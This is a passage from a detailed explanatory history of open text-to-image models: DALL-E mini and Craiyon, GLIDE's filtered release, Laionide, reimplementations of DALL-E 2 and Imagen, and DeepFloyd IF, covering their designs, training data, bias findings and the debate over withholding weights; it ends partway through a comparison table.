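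The group labelled most of the offensive pictures in LAION-5B but left them in so that researchers could study them. It tried to remove illegal ones, but researchers later found some in the dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues called LAION-5B unfinished and advised against using it in products. The licence on the links and texts did not prohibit this, though, and the builders of Stable Diffusion trained their public model on parts of the collection within months.

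## DALL-E mini and Craiyon

Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer in Houston, built the first version of DALL-E mini with seven collaborators in July 2021. The next month, Schuhmann judged it to be far behind the original DALL-E. By June 2022 it had more than 200,000 users a day, according to TIME's *Fun AI Apps Are Everywhere Right Now*. Many people who had read about DALL-E 2 but could not use it tried DALL-E mini instead.

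### Building a small DALL-E in a month

Dayma read OpenAI's announcement in January 2021 and promised on Twitter to build something similar. He told Rao, in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*, that he then did nothing for six months. In July, Google and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models, held a competition in which teams could use Google's processors and ask both companies' engineers for help. Dayma proposed a copy of DALL-E, and his team's entry won.

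OpenAI had not released the generator's code, but Dayma could work from its paper. He told TIME that the paper gave "a lot of critical elements" and that he could not have built his program without it.

*DALL-E Mini Explained*, the technical report the team posted on Weights & Biases, a site for tracking training runs, describes a design that reuses existing models wherever possible instead of copying DALL-E part by part. VQGAN, the image model that Crowson had steered with CLIP, served as the tokenizer. The encoder that processes the caption came from BART, a published language model trained to restore damaged sentences. The team used OpenAI's CLIP to select the best results. The main part left to train was the decoder, which generates the image tokens.

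DALL-E processes the caption and the image as one sequence and learns to predict both. DALL-E mini processes the caption in a separate encoder, which can encode each word using the words before and after it. DALL-E mini's training loss therefore includes only the image term of DALL-E's loss.

One of the team's prompts was "logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado". The program splits these words into text tokens, and the encoder turns the tokens into lists of numbers. The decoder then receives a start marker and, like DALL-E's transformer, generates image tokens one at a time, choosing each from VQGAN's vocabulary of 16,384 entries. After 256 steps, the tokens form a 16 by 16 grid, which VQGAN's decoder turns into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. For the samples in the report, the team generated 128 pictures per prompt and kept the eight that CLIP scored highest.

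The avocado armchair came out well, but the model could produce nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer". The prompt had to be "an illustration of a computer". The team advised writing prompts that resembled the captions in the training data.

The short grid meant that training took less compute, but it made the pictures crude. Each token covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, four times the area of a DALL-E token's patch. A choice among 16,384 entries carries 14 bits, so the decoder has to describe a whole picture in 448 bytes, compared with 1,664 bytes for DALL-E's 1,024 tokens. Dayma said in BBC Science Focus' *Dall-E mini* that the short sequence caused mistakes everywhere, but that people notice a misplaced eye far more than a misshapen tree.

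VQGAN made the problem with faces worse because its training photographs contained few of them. The team trained it for about 20 more hours on a broader set of pictures, but faces hardly improved.

The main training run used about 15 million captioned pictures and lasted three days on one Google machine with eight processors. The pictures came from two public collections of web images and from the part of YFCC100M that OpenAI had selected for its own research. At Google's prices, the run would have cost less than 200 dollars and earlier experiments about 1,000 more, but Google provided the machine for free. The model was still improving when the event ended and the team lost access to the machine.

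The team also compared its model with a trained version of Wang's DALLE-pytorch, again choosing the best eight of 128 pictures for each. It judged its own pictures somewhat more detailed and relevant to the prompt, but said DALL-E's were "still of a much higher quality".

### DALL-E Mega

After the competition, Dayma trained a larger model, DALL-E Mega, in the spring of 2022. It has 2.6 billion parameters, more than six times as many as DALL-E mini. His public training log, Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*, records 24 encoder layers, 24 decoder layers, and more than 1.8 billion training examples, counting repeats. The log also includes changes that didn't help, such as adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dayma abandoned it about 250 million examples later.

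Mega ran on 32 machines of the type used to train DALL-E mini, and by 9 June 2022 it had been running for 40 to 45 days. At the hourly rate in the first report, this would cost roughly 74,000 to 83,000 dollars, compared with about 200 dollars for DALL-E mini. Dayma published the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify them.

The larger model, Mega, produced somewhat better pictures. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 generators by win rate, the chance that a model would beat another of the 26 picked at random. Mega's win rate was 59% for matching the prompt and 36% for realism, compared with 44% and 28% for DALL-E mini and 97% and 100% for DALL-E 2. Mega still encoded each picture as 256 tokens, so its extra parameters could not restore detail that the tokenizer had discarded.

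OpenAI never released the original DALL-E, so Lee and colleagues could not include it, and the table gives only the builders' comparison for it. Mega's number of training pairs comes from The Decoder's *DALL-E mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now*.

| | DALL-E | DALL-E mini | DALL-E Mega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 0.4 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Training pairs | 250 million | About 15 million | About 30 million |
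| Image tokens per picture | 1,024 | 256 | 256 |
| Hardware | 1,024 graphics processors | One machine with 8 Google processors | 32 machines with 8 Google processors each |
| Training time | 430,000 steps | 3 days | At least 40 days |
| Picture quality | Much better than DALL-E mini's, according to the latter's builders | Landscapes good; people and animals poor | Better than DALL-E mini's, but far less realistic than DALL-E 2's |

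### June 2022

The public demo of DALL-E mini opened on 30 July 2021, but few people outside the field noticed it for most of a year. Brandwatch (2022), which tracks social media, counted about 40 mentions a day at the end of May 2022. On 4 June a post on Tumblr spread widely, and interest on Twitter rose soon afterwards.

The model had improved by then. Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini* explains that the project's engineers ran the demo on the half-trained Mega so that users would get the best pictures available. Press reports in June still described a program 27 times smaller than DALL-E. That was true of the 2021 model, but many of the pictures people were sharing probably came from Mega, which was less than five times smaller. Dayma thought the program spread once it could handle more complicated prompts and draw recognisable celebrities.

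The engineers also saw huge spikes in traffic to the demo when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and again when Google announced Imagen. Google supplied the demo's processors for free while giving the public no access to Imagen.

Published figures for the number of pictures made with DALL-E mini differ by a factor of a thousand. The Decoder, citing Hugging Face, reported up to 50,000 a day. The Algorithmic Bridge's July 2022 newsletter article *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2* put the peak at more than 50 million.

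The engineers' records support the higher figure. In early June the servers were receiving about 1,200 requests a minute, rising to about 2,000 after the engineers removed a limit on connections. Each successful request returned nine pictures, so the higher rate would amount to about 26 million pictures a day. The servers generated more pictures than they returned. In one set-up they produced 16 candidates for each prompt, which would amount to 46 million a day. Some requests failed, so the true number was lower, but 50,000 pictures would not have been enough for even a tenth of the 200,000 daily users. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 that September, it counted about 2 million pictures a day.

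### What people made

Users mostly made jokes. Texas Public Radio's *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* (2022) described pictures of a robot vacuum cleaner at the bottom of the Mariana Trench and Darth Vader stealing a unicycle on security-camera footage. A Twitter account started in February that collected such pictures passed a million followers. Prompts for security-camera and wildlife-camera footage were popular, perhaps because viewers expect those pictures to be grainy. Dayma said his most ambitious test had been the Eiffel Tower on the moon. He also said small businesses were using the program for graphics when they couldn't afford a designer.

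BBC Science Focus reported that the program accepted any prompt and that people used it to make racist images and to depict extreme violence and real traumatic events. According to The Decoder, it also produced explicit images of celebrities and children.

Sources disagree about whether the training data was filtered. *DALL·E Mini Model Card* (Dayma, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which describes the model's uses and faults, says the data was unfiltered. TIME reported that Dayma filtered out the worst content. In *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, Dayma told Al-Sibai that he had tried to stop innocent prompts from producing sexual pictures, and that this seemed to be working. The card lists only the 2021 model's training datasets, so Dayma may have filtered the data for Mega. Either way, filtering the data would not have stopped users from typing offensive prompts.

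Lee and colleagues tested how often models produce unsuitable pictures when nobody asks for them. Their prompts contained nothing offensive but tended to produce such pictures in other generators. DALL-E mini produced them less than 1% of the time, and Stable Diffusion more than 10%. The result supports Dayma's claim about innocent prompts, but the test did not cover deliberate attempts to make such pictures.

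The model card forbids impersonation without consent, disinformation, and the kinds of demeaning or sexual pictures that worried OpenAI and Google. The project could have enforced these rules on its own website, but not against people who downloaded the weights.

### Bias

In their 2021 technical report, Dayma and colleagues described stereotypes in DALL-E mini's pictures. Prompts for engineers, doctors, scientists and construction workers mostly produced white men, while prompts for nurses and secretaries typically produced women. Most people in the pictures were white, except for a few subjects such as athletes. The team added in the model card that the pictures could show white people in positions of privilege over people of colour.

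Reporters found the same pattern. When TIME entered "CEO", all nine pictures showed a white man in a suit, and "woman" produced only white women. The AI Incident Database lists other articles from 2022, including one on racist pictures and another on the program's unexplained tendency to draw women in saris.

The team could not say where the stereotypes came from. About 70% of its image-caption pairs came from Conceptual 12M. A preliminary study of how words for gender, age and ethnicity appeared in that dataset's captions had found no severe bias. But such a check would miss bias in the images, for example if photographs captioned only "doctor" nearly always showed a white man. The team also suspected its other datasets and the BART and CLIP models.

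Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable result, which is hard to reconcile with these reports. They found that DALL-E mini had one of the lowest levels of gender bias among the 26 models they tested, with a win rate of 96%, compared with 10% for DALL-E 2. However, they used CLIP to decide whether each picture showed a man or a woman, and CLIP may well have sorted smeared faces almost at random, which would make the results look balanced. DALL-E mini's builders had warned that the poor quality of the faces made bias difficult to study. TIME's grid of nine men in suits is a tiny sample, but readers can check the images themselves.

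### The claim that withholding was futile

The Algorithmic Bridge argued that DALL-E mini had beaten DALL-E 2 and that open-source AI "will win eventually", because people had flocked to a worse program that they could use. But the article also conceded that DALL-E 2's unavailability was a key reason for DALL-E mini's success, and predicted that most users would move to OpenAI's program once they could. DALL-E mini's popularity therefore shows that people wanted to generate pictures and would not wait for OpenAI, but not that it had matched DALL-E 2.

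Realism matters more for the labs' fears about deception, and DALL-E mini's pictures were far from realistic. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told TIME that she doubted any user took the pictures for real things. Shuman Ghosemajumder, a former head of AI at the security company F5, made the same point in Popular Science's *The Dall-E Mini image generator's ridiculousness might be its main appeal*, and expected the danger to come with better models. Dayma called the poor quality "a big advantage", because it let people discover the technology without posing a risk. That goes somewhat too far, since a crude picture of a recognisable person can still humiliate them, but few people would have mistaken one for a photograph.

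Withholding models did less to contain harms that don't depend on realistic images. Google withheld Imagen partly because it reproduced social stereotypes, but by June, DALL-E mini, built from a public dataset and a published method, was producing images with similar faults for hundreds of thousands of people a day.

The labs had also supplied much of what Dayma needed to copy DALL-E. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, described to TIME a "copycat effect", in which showing that a goal is reachable makes it less risky for others to pursue. Dayma's project closely fits this description, since he started because of OpenAI's announcement, relied on its paper and ranked his pictures with its CLIP model. His success is therefore evidence that withholding the weights does not give a lab control over image generation once it has published the method. It is much weaker evidence about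 what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the method secret too.

Some people thought DALL-E mini made the public safer. Ziv Epstein, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Texas Public Radio that making such pictures "kind of inoculates" people, "maybe, against misinformation". Dayma told Rao that deepfakes were more dangerous when only a few people could make them. Neither offered evidence, and someone who learned from DALL-E mini that generated faces are smeared would have been poorly prepared for a generator that drew them well.

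### Craiyon

In June 2022 OpenAI asked Dayma to change the program's name to avoid confusion, and he renamed it Craiyon. The Algorithmic Bridge article reported that many people on Twitter and Reddit had mixed up DALL-E mini and DALL-E 2. Dayma told Al-Sibai that he had meant the original name as a tribute and that about 300 other projects used it too. He moved the program to its own website and planned to pay for it with advertising and premium accounts while keeping a free version.

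Craiyon still worked that way in 2026. The company is in Houston. It has at most ten employees, according to RankmyAI (2026), and raised its first round of investment in April 2023, according to ToolJunction's *Craiyon, Inc*. Fritz AI's *Craiyon Review* describes a free service with advertisements and watermarks, and individual subscriptions from about $6 to $24 a month. In *getimg.ai vs Craiyon* (2026), a competitor disputes that the free service is unlimited and argues that Craiyon has improved more slowly than the best generators. The competitor has an interest in saying so, but in July 2022 the newsletter had similarly predicted that the program would keep a following mainly among people who liked its style.

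## GLIDE and DALL-E 2: a filtered release and the copies that followed

By the time DALL-E mini became popular, OpenAI had moved on from the design that DALL-E mini copied to diffusion, with GLIDE in December 2021 and DALL-E 2 in April 2022. OpenAI withheld the 3.5-billion-parameter GLIDE model and released a 300-million-parameter one trained on pictures without people. Outsiders retrained the small model on the kinds of pictures OpenAI had filtered out and tried to rebuild DALL-E 2 from its paper.

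### What OpenAI removed from GLIDE

Nichol and colleagues reported that human judges preferred the full GLIDE's pictures to DALL-E's 87% of the time for realism and 69% of the time for matching the caption, even though CLIP was used to pick the best of DALL-E's pictures but not of GLIDE's. GLIDE could also edit photographs. The user erased part of a picture and described what should go there, and the model filled the gap in matching light and style. This ability added to the researchers' worry about convincing fakes.

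For the public version, the team gathered several hundred million other pictures from the internet and filtered them. The most drastic filter removed pictures of people. To build it, the team labelled several thousand pictures by hand as showing a person or not, extracted features from each with CLIP, and trained a simple classifier on them. They set the classifier to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, which meant accepting more false alarms. An early version missed some people who were in dim light or partly hidden, and switching to a finer-grained CLIP model fixed the cases the team knew about. The team checked 1,024 pictures and found no people the filter had missed.

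The team built the violence filter in a similar way, starting from a CLIP search for words such as "weapon" and labelling borderline pictures over several rounds. A similar search found hardly any hate symbols, so they collected pictures of two, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and trained a filter on those. They expected that other hateful symbols, especially ones less familiar to Americans, remained in the data.

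### Testing the small model

Before the release, the researchers tried to get unwanted images from the filtered model. None of their prompts produced a recognisable human. They also tested the model with other software, as a user might. They ran it in a program published by Katherine Crowson that steers a diffusion model with CLIP, much as VQGAN-CLIP steers VQGAN. Guided by the public CLIP model, which was trained on unfiltered images, the filtered GLIDE produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery.

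The team then ran Crowson's program with a diffusion model that was already public. The results were about as good as the filtered GLIDE's, and often more recognisable. The filtered GLIDE therefore added little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with other tools, at least for the prompts the team tried. The researchers were less sure about editing, since the small model could still fill in erased parts of a photograph. They left the possible misuse of that ability to further study.

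The model still produced stereotypes even with images of people filtered out of its training data. It generated more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and usually generated something like a church for "a religious place".

The released model was worse than the full one both because it was smaller and because it had seen less. To separate the two causes, Nichol and colleagues trained another 300-million-parameter model on the full data. They rated it against the large model on the chess-style scale they used for guidance, where a lead of $\Delta$ points means an expected win rate of

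$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

With each model at its best guidance setting, the large one led by 105 points for realism and 70 for matching the caption. It should therefore win about 65% of comparisons on realism and 60% on caption matching, a clear advantage but a modest one for a model more than ten times the size.

It is harder to say how much the filtering hurt image quality, because OpenAI never scored the filtered model. Most of its test prompts involved people, so the results would have been unfair to a model that could not draw them. In the sample pictures, both models trained on the full data were much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The filtered model also drew a worse recycling symbol than its unfiltered counterpart, although no filter had targeted such symbols. The researchers suspected that this was because it had fewer pictures to learn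 from. In the document that accompanied the weights, OpenAI advised against commercial use.

### Laionide

Outsiders began to undo the filtering within two months. Clay Mullis, a volunteer in the LAION community, fine-tuned the small GLIDE on a sample of LAION-400M, which contains many pictures of people. Mullis (2022) announced improvements to the resulting model, Laionide, on 15 February. Stability AI donated computing time to train two further versions on tens of millions more pictures.

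For the third version, LAION published OpenAI's pictures and its own side by side for the prompt "People are walking with umbrellas in the rain", the kind of prompt that OpenAI had tried to make useless. When training the second version, the volunteers still left out pictures that LAION's records marked as probably sexual, and captions that contained slurs. Like the volunteers, anyone else with the weights could replace OpenAI's judgement about what the model should learn with their own.

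OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a later account of its data filters, explains why this is easy. The company filtered strictly because it could always teach a model new things with more data, whereas making a model forget is much harder. That reasoning favours strict filters for a model that stays on the company's servers, but once the weights are public, anyone else can also train the model on new data.

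Fine-tuning does not add parameters, though, so Laionide, for which LAION published sample pictures but no scores, could not easily recover what GLIDE had lost by being small. OpenAI therefore probably limited misuse for longer by releasing a weak model than by filtering the training data. The filter still stopped misuse by casual users, who ran the model without modifying it.

### How DALL-E 2 works

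DALL-E 2 reuses GLIDE as one part of a longer chain. Engineers call the lists of numbers that CLIP produces embeddings, and Ramesh and colleagues built a system that runs CLIP's picture network backwards, from an embedding to a picture. They called the design unCLIP. It draws a picture as follows:

1. CLIP's text network turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior, with 1 billion parameters, predicts an image embedding, which is the list of numbers that CLIP might assign to a picture with that caption. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise in 64 steps. The program does this twice and keeps the embedding that scores higher against the caption.
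3. The decoder, a version of the 3.5-billion-parameter GLIDE altered to accept an image embedding, draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in 250 steps.
4. Two upsamplers enlarge the picture. One has 700 million parameters and takes it to 256 by 256 pixels, and the other has 300 million and takes it to 1,024 by 1,024. Neither uses the caption.

If $c$ is the caption, $x$ the picture and $z$ its image embedding, the chain splits one hard problem into two:

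$$P(x\mid c)=P(x\mid z,c)\,P(z\mid c)$$

The prior supplies $P(z\mid c)$, a choice of what the picture should contain, and the decoder supplies $P(x\mid z,c)$, a way to paint it. To train the prior, engineers add noise to the embedding of a real picture and ask the network, $h_\theta$, to recover the original:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\;\lVert h_\theta(z_t,t,c)-z\rVert^2\;\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the embedding after $t$ steps of noise. GLIDE is trained to predict the noise, but the team found that predicting the clean embedding worked better for the prior.

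Ramesh and colleagues used small models to test whether the prior was needed, since CLIP already gives the caption an embedding of its own. When they fed the text embedding to a decoder that expected an image embedding, the FID was 16.55. A decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16, and the full chain with a prior scored 7.99. Human judges also preferred the full chain to the text-trained decoder, but by a smaller margin, choosing it 57% of the time for realism and 53% for matching the caption.

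In the DALL-E 2 paper's own test, judges preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE 48.9% of the time for realism, 45.3% for matching the caption and 70.5% for variety. Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures for a caption converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2, the prior sets the content before guidance acts on the decoder, so guidance makes the pictures sharper without making them alike.

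The design also had a drawback. A CLIP embedding records that a picture contains a red cube and a blue cube, but apparently not which cube is on top or even which color belongs to which cube, and DALL-E 2 mixed up the cubes more often than GLIDE did. It also garbled the words on a sign meant to read "deep learning". These results are for the research model, and OpenAI published no comparable scores for the product.

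### Filtering DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI filtered only graphic violence and sexual content from DALL-E 2's training data, leaving in pictures of people, because it planned to keep the model on its own servers, where it could check each request. The engineers started training a classifier with a few hundred examples of each category, then looked for its mistakes. To find more of the harmful pictures it missed, they searched for ones similar to the known misses and asked people to label them. The final filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless.

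To check the effect, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but Vox reported that it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

The company traced the change by counting words in captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested two explanations, that women appear in sexual contexts on the web more often than men do, and that the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women.

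OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example imagines a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. Nobody can sort hundreds of millions of pictures by hand into all the groups that a filter might affect, so the engineers trained another classifier to guess whether a given picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. The weight of the picture is then

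$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The engineers deliberately kept this classifier weak because a strong one could have learned the filter's exact rule, and they wanted it to detect only broad kinds of picture that had become rarer.

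After the correction, the weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their values in the unfiltered data. The retrained model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had gone wrong. The correction undid the bias the filter had added, but not the bias in the original data, including the surplus of male chief executives. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company later loosened the filters for DALL·E 3, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

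OpenAI also found that earlier versions of the system sometimes reproduced training pictures. When it tested 50,000 prompts from the training data, it found a few hundred copies, almost all simple graphics that appeared many times in the data with small changes, such as one clock face showing different hours. Removing near-duplicates cut almost a quarter of the data. The company had feared that this would make the pictures worse, but judges slightly preferred the new model, and a repeat of the test found no copies.

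OpenAI did not release the filtered data or the classifiers, so none of this work carried over to the reimplementations. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the paper had to find other images and decide how to clean them.

### Rebuilding DALL-E 2

Phil Wang, who had written DALLE-pytorch, opened a code repository for a copy of DALL-E 2 on 7 April 2022, within a week of OpenAI's announcement. In *DALLE2-pytorch*, Wang (as lucidrains, 2022) divided the training into three stages, for CLIP, the decoder and the prior, and called CLIP the most important. Outsiders could skip that stage by using a CLIP model that OpenAI had released, although the one in DALL-E 2 was probably better. The code went further than DALLE-pytorch, with volunteers running it on 800 GPUs at once and at least one research group using it to train a working prior.

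It also went out of date quickly. On 23 May, less than seven weeks after the project started, Wang added a note that DALL-E 2 was no longer the best published method. Google had just described Imagen, which Wang called "way simpler", and some of the planned work moved to Imagen.

Volunteers at LAION continued working on the DALL-E 2 copy. Stability AI again gave them computing time, and LAION (2022) wrote that the models would not exist without it. The upload history of LAION's *DALLE2-PyTorch* (2022) includes a decoder on 11 July, whose file name suggests 1.5 billion parameters and training on the English part of LAION-5B. LAION uploaded new weights for the prior on 20 July. An upsampler followed, which made every part of the chain publicly available.

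It is hard to establish whether the parts worked well together. The collection takes up 202 gigabytes, but LAION's description of it is only 21 bytes long, too short to include test scores. The team seems to have regarded the prior as useful by itself. LAION's *conditioned-prior* page recommends the model to anyone who has a caption and needs an image embedding, for instance to improve pictures from VQGAN and CLIP. It also warns readers not to confuse this recreation of one part of a paper with OpenAI's service.

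The first copy with published scores came from Kakao Brain, which had made minDALL-E a year earlier. According to Asia Business Daily, the company released Karlo 1.0 on 1 December 2022. Karlo follows the unCLIP design, with several changes that reduce computation. It uses one of OpenAI's public CLIP models, including that model's text network in place of the large one in DALL-E 2's decoder. It generates images at 64 by 64 pixels and upscales them to a maximum of 256 by 256 in only seven steps.

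| | DALL-E 2 (research model) | LAION's copy | Karlo 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights public | No | From July 2022 | December 2022 |
| Prior | 1 billion parameters | Released, size not stated | 1 billion |
| Decoder | 3.5 billion | 1.5 billion, by its file name | 0.9 billion |
| Upsamplers | 0.7 and 0.3 billion | Released, size not stated | Two of 0.7 billion, used in turn for one enlargement |
| Pictures for training the generator | About 250 million | Drawn from LAION's collections | 115 million |
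| FID on COCO | 10.39 | None published | 14.43 |

Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M* reports an FID score of 14.43 with 50 decoder steps, which worsened only to 15.24 with 25. Karlo scored better than the original DALL-E and somewhat worse than GLIDE. The comparison with DALL-E 2 is probably unfair to Karlo, because OpenAI used a decoder guidance scale of 1.25 and Kakao Brain used 8, and strong guidance worsens FID by making the pictures less varied. Even so, FID does not measure whether people would have liked Karlo's pictures as much as DALL-E 2's.

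Karlo was good enough to use, and its licence allowed commercial products, although Kakao Brain strongly recommended adding a safety checker to the output. But few people still needed it, because Stable Diffusion had been free to download since August and OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in September. On Replicate, a website that runs open models for a fee, cjwbw's *karlo* page records about 1,700 uses, compared with 62,000 for LAION's third Laionide. These counts are a rough guide, since people could run either model elsewhere, but they don't suggest that the public had been waiting for a copy of DALL-E 2.

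Kakao Brain did not release everything it had. On the page that offered Karlo's weights, it directed anyone who wanted a better version, trained on more and better data, to its own app. In July 2023 it announced Karlo 2.0, which was trained on about 300 million pairs and could produce images up to 2,048 pixels on a side, according to Asia Business Daily's *Photorealistic Images in Just 3 Seconds... Kakao Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 2.0'*. Kakao offered that version to developers through its servers, with usage limits and an operating policy.

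## Imagen: code within days, comparable weights within a year

Google published its Imagen paper in May 2022, while volunteers were still rebuilding DALL-E 2. Imagen's method was simpler than DALL-E 2's and gave better results. Phil Wang published code for a reimplementation within days, but comparable trained weights did not appear until April 2023, when Stability AI and its research lab DeepFloyd released DeepFloyd IF.

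### How Imagen draws a picture

DALL-E 2 first predicts a CLIP embedding and then paints a picture from it. Imagen skips that stage and passes the words of the prompt straight to the image networks:

1. T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone, turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each text token. The part of T5-XXL that does this has 4.6 billion parameters.
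2. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
3. An upsampler with 600 million parameters enlarges it to 256 by 256.
4. Another upsampler, with 400 million, enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024.

Unlike DALL-E 2's upsamplers, Imagen's take the caption as input. Saharia and colleagues could therefore generate one small image and finish it as a photograph or an oil painting by changing the prompt for the two upsampling steps.

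Google's researchers trained Imagen's image networks on about 860 million captioned pictures, 460 million from Google's internal collections and the rest from LAION-400M. They kept the weights of the language model, T5, frozen during training. They could therefore run each caption through T5 once, store the result and leave T5 out of the training loop, which saved a great deal of computation.

An upsampler trains on shrunken photographs, but in use it receives the base model's output, which has flaws not found in photographs. To prepare the upsamplers for this, the team added a random amount of noise to the small pictures during training and gave the network the noise level as an input. The upsamplers learned to repair their input as well as enlarge it, and to rely more on the prompt.

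Imagen also needed a remedy for the garish colours that strong guidance produces. At each step, the program can work out from the noisy picture $x_t$ and the guided noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ what the finished picture would look like:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Pixel values in the training pictures lie between −1 and 1. Guidance exaggerates $\hat\epsilon$, which pushes many values of $\hat x_0$ outside that range. The network then has to continue from a kind of picture that it never met in training, and the error grows with each step. Cutting every excess value back to −1 or 1 prevents blank images, but it leaves large areas at full saturation. Saharia and colleagues instead used what they called dynamic thresholding:

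$$\hat x_0'=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(\hat x_0,\,-m,\,m)}{m},\qquad m=\max\bigl(1,\;P_{99.5}(|\hat x_0|)\bigr)$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the value that 99.5% of the pixels stay below, and $\mathrm{clip}$ sets anything beyond $\pm m$ to the nearer limit. The paper's sample pictures were made with this 99.5% setting. If $m$ is 2, a pixel at 1.6 becomes 0.8, whereas the cruder method would set it to 1. The paper includes the three lines of code needed for the correction.

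### A larger language model

The paper's main finding is that enlarging the text encoder, the network that reads the prompt, improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network. Saharia and colleagues paired a small image network of 300 million parameters with T5 models of five sizes, two versions of an older language model called BERT, and CLIP's text network. The pictures improved steadily as T5 grew. Enlarging the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also improved them, but less.

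T5-XXL and CLIP scored about the same on COCO's everyday captions. On DrawBench, Google's set of 200 harder prompts, human judges preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories. The experiment doesn't show whether T5-XXL did better because it was trained only on text or because it was bigger, since text encoders like CLIP's are generally much smaller than large language models.

DrawBench includes prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut" and "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring", and tests of colour, counting, position, spelling mistakes and lettering. For each prompt, judges saw eight random pictures from each of two models and chose the better set, or neither. Twenty-five judges rated each category. They clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for matching the prompt in 7 of the 11 categories, and for image quality in all 11. Imagen beat GLIDE in 8 categories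 for matching the prompt and 10 for image quality. It also easily beat a latent diffusion model, an early relative of Stable Diffusion.

Google chose these prompts, and the choice may have favoured Imagen. One category came from a critical study of DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus and colleagues, and another from a Reddit forum about DALL-E 2, so both used prompts people had picked with that model in mind. But Imagen also had a better FID than DALL-E 2 on COCO, where judges gave its pictures 91.4 out of 100 for matching the caption, compared with 91.9 for the real photographs.

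The finding helped anyone who wanted to copy Imagen, because Google had already released the most important part, the text encoder. Its T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), came with code, data and trained models of up to 11 billion parameters. The weights of a revised version, Google's *t5-v1_1-xxl* (2020), had been on Hugging Face since November 2020 under a licence that allows commercial use. Groups rebuilding Imagen could download the encoder and start on the image networks, whereas those rebuilding DALL-E 2 had to train or find a prior.

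### Wang's code

Wang created the repository for his Imagen reimplementation on 23 May 2022, according to *lucidrains/imagen-pytorch*, its entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. The same day, he noted in his DALL-E 2 project that Google had overtaken OpenAI. Two days later, a blog reposted the Imagen project's instructions as *Imagen Open Source implementation from the same developer* (2022). Wang still marked the code as work in progress, but anyone could install it with one command.

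The example in those instructions sets up a base network and one upsampler, then trains each on random numbers in place of pictures and captions. According to a comment, the user should repeat this "for many many many many steps" with real data before generating a picture of a whale. Without that training, the program could load Google's T5 and encode a prompt, but the image networks would return only noise.

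The first version was also not yet a faithful copy. In later acknowledgements, Wang credited volunteers with finding that the image network lacked some of its internal connections, that the program handled the upsamplers' noise levels wrongly, and that one memory-saving design shifted the colours. Wang took outside advice on which version of T5 to use. According to the paper, Google tried different noise levels when generating images and kept the best, and Wang's task list has an entry to "figure out what is this sweep they do at inference time". By 2025 the project had 513 recorded changes from 21 people.

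Some volunteers trained small models with it. *Partial Laion 400M on Imagen*, a Weights & Biases log, records one volunteer's runs in 2022 on part of LAION-400M. The volunteer used rented processors and whatever Google's Colab service assigned, which on one lucky occasion was an A100, a processor built for data centres. Memory limited the size of the networks. In August, the company AssemblyAI published MinImagen, an even smaller version meant to teach programmers how the method works.

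Stability AI sponsored Wang, and LAION's volunteers offered to help with training, but the project never released a general model. In 2025 its FAQ still said that no trained model existed and that one would probably appear "within the year". Researchers did use the code in fields where a modest number of images is enough, including heart ultrasound, tissue slides and floor plans.

### DeepFloyd IF

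DeepFloyd IF came out eleven months after Google's paper. DeepFloyd acknowledged the model's origin by titling the software package "DeepFloyd-IF (Imagen Free)". Its developers used the revised version of the same frozen T5-XXL encoder and the same three image sizes. Like Google, they withheld the captions from a tenth of the training examples. They built the upsamplers on Efficient U-Net, a fast network design from Google's paper.

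IF differs most from Imagen in the size of its base model. DeepFloyd trained three sizes, the largest with more than twice as many parameters as Google's. The table's figures for IF come from DeepFloyd's *GHARTHUR/IF*, a copy of the project's code page, and from the model card and licence that Stability AI published with the weights.

| | Imagen | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|
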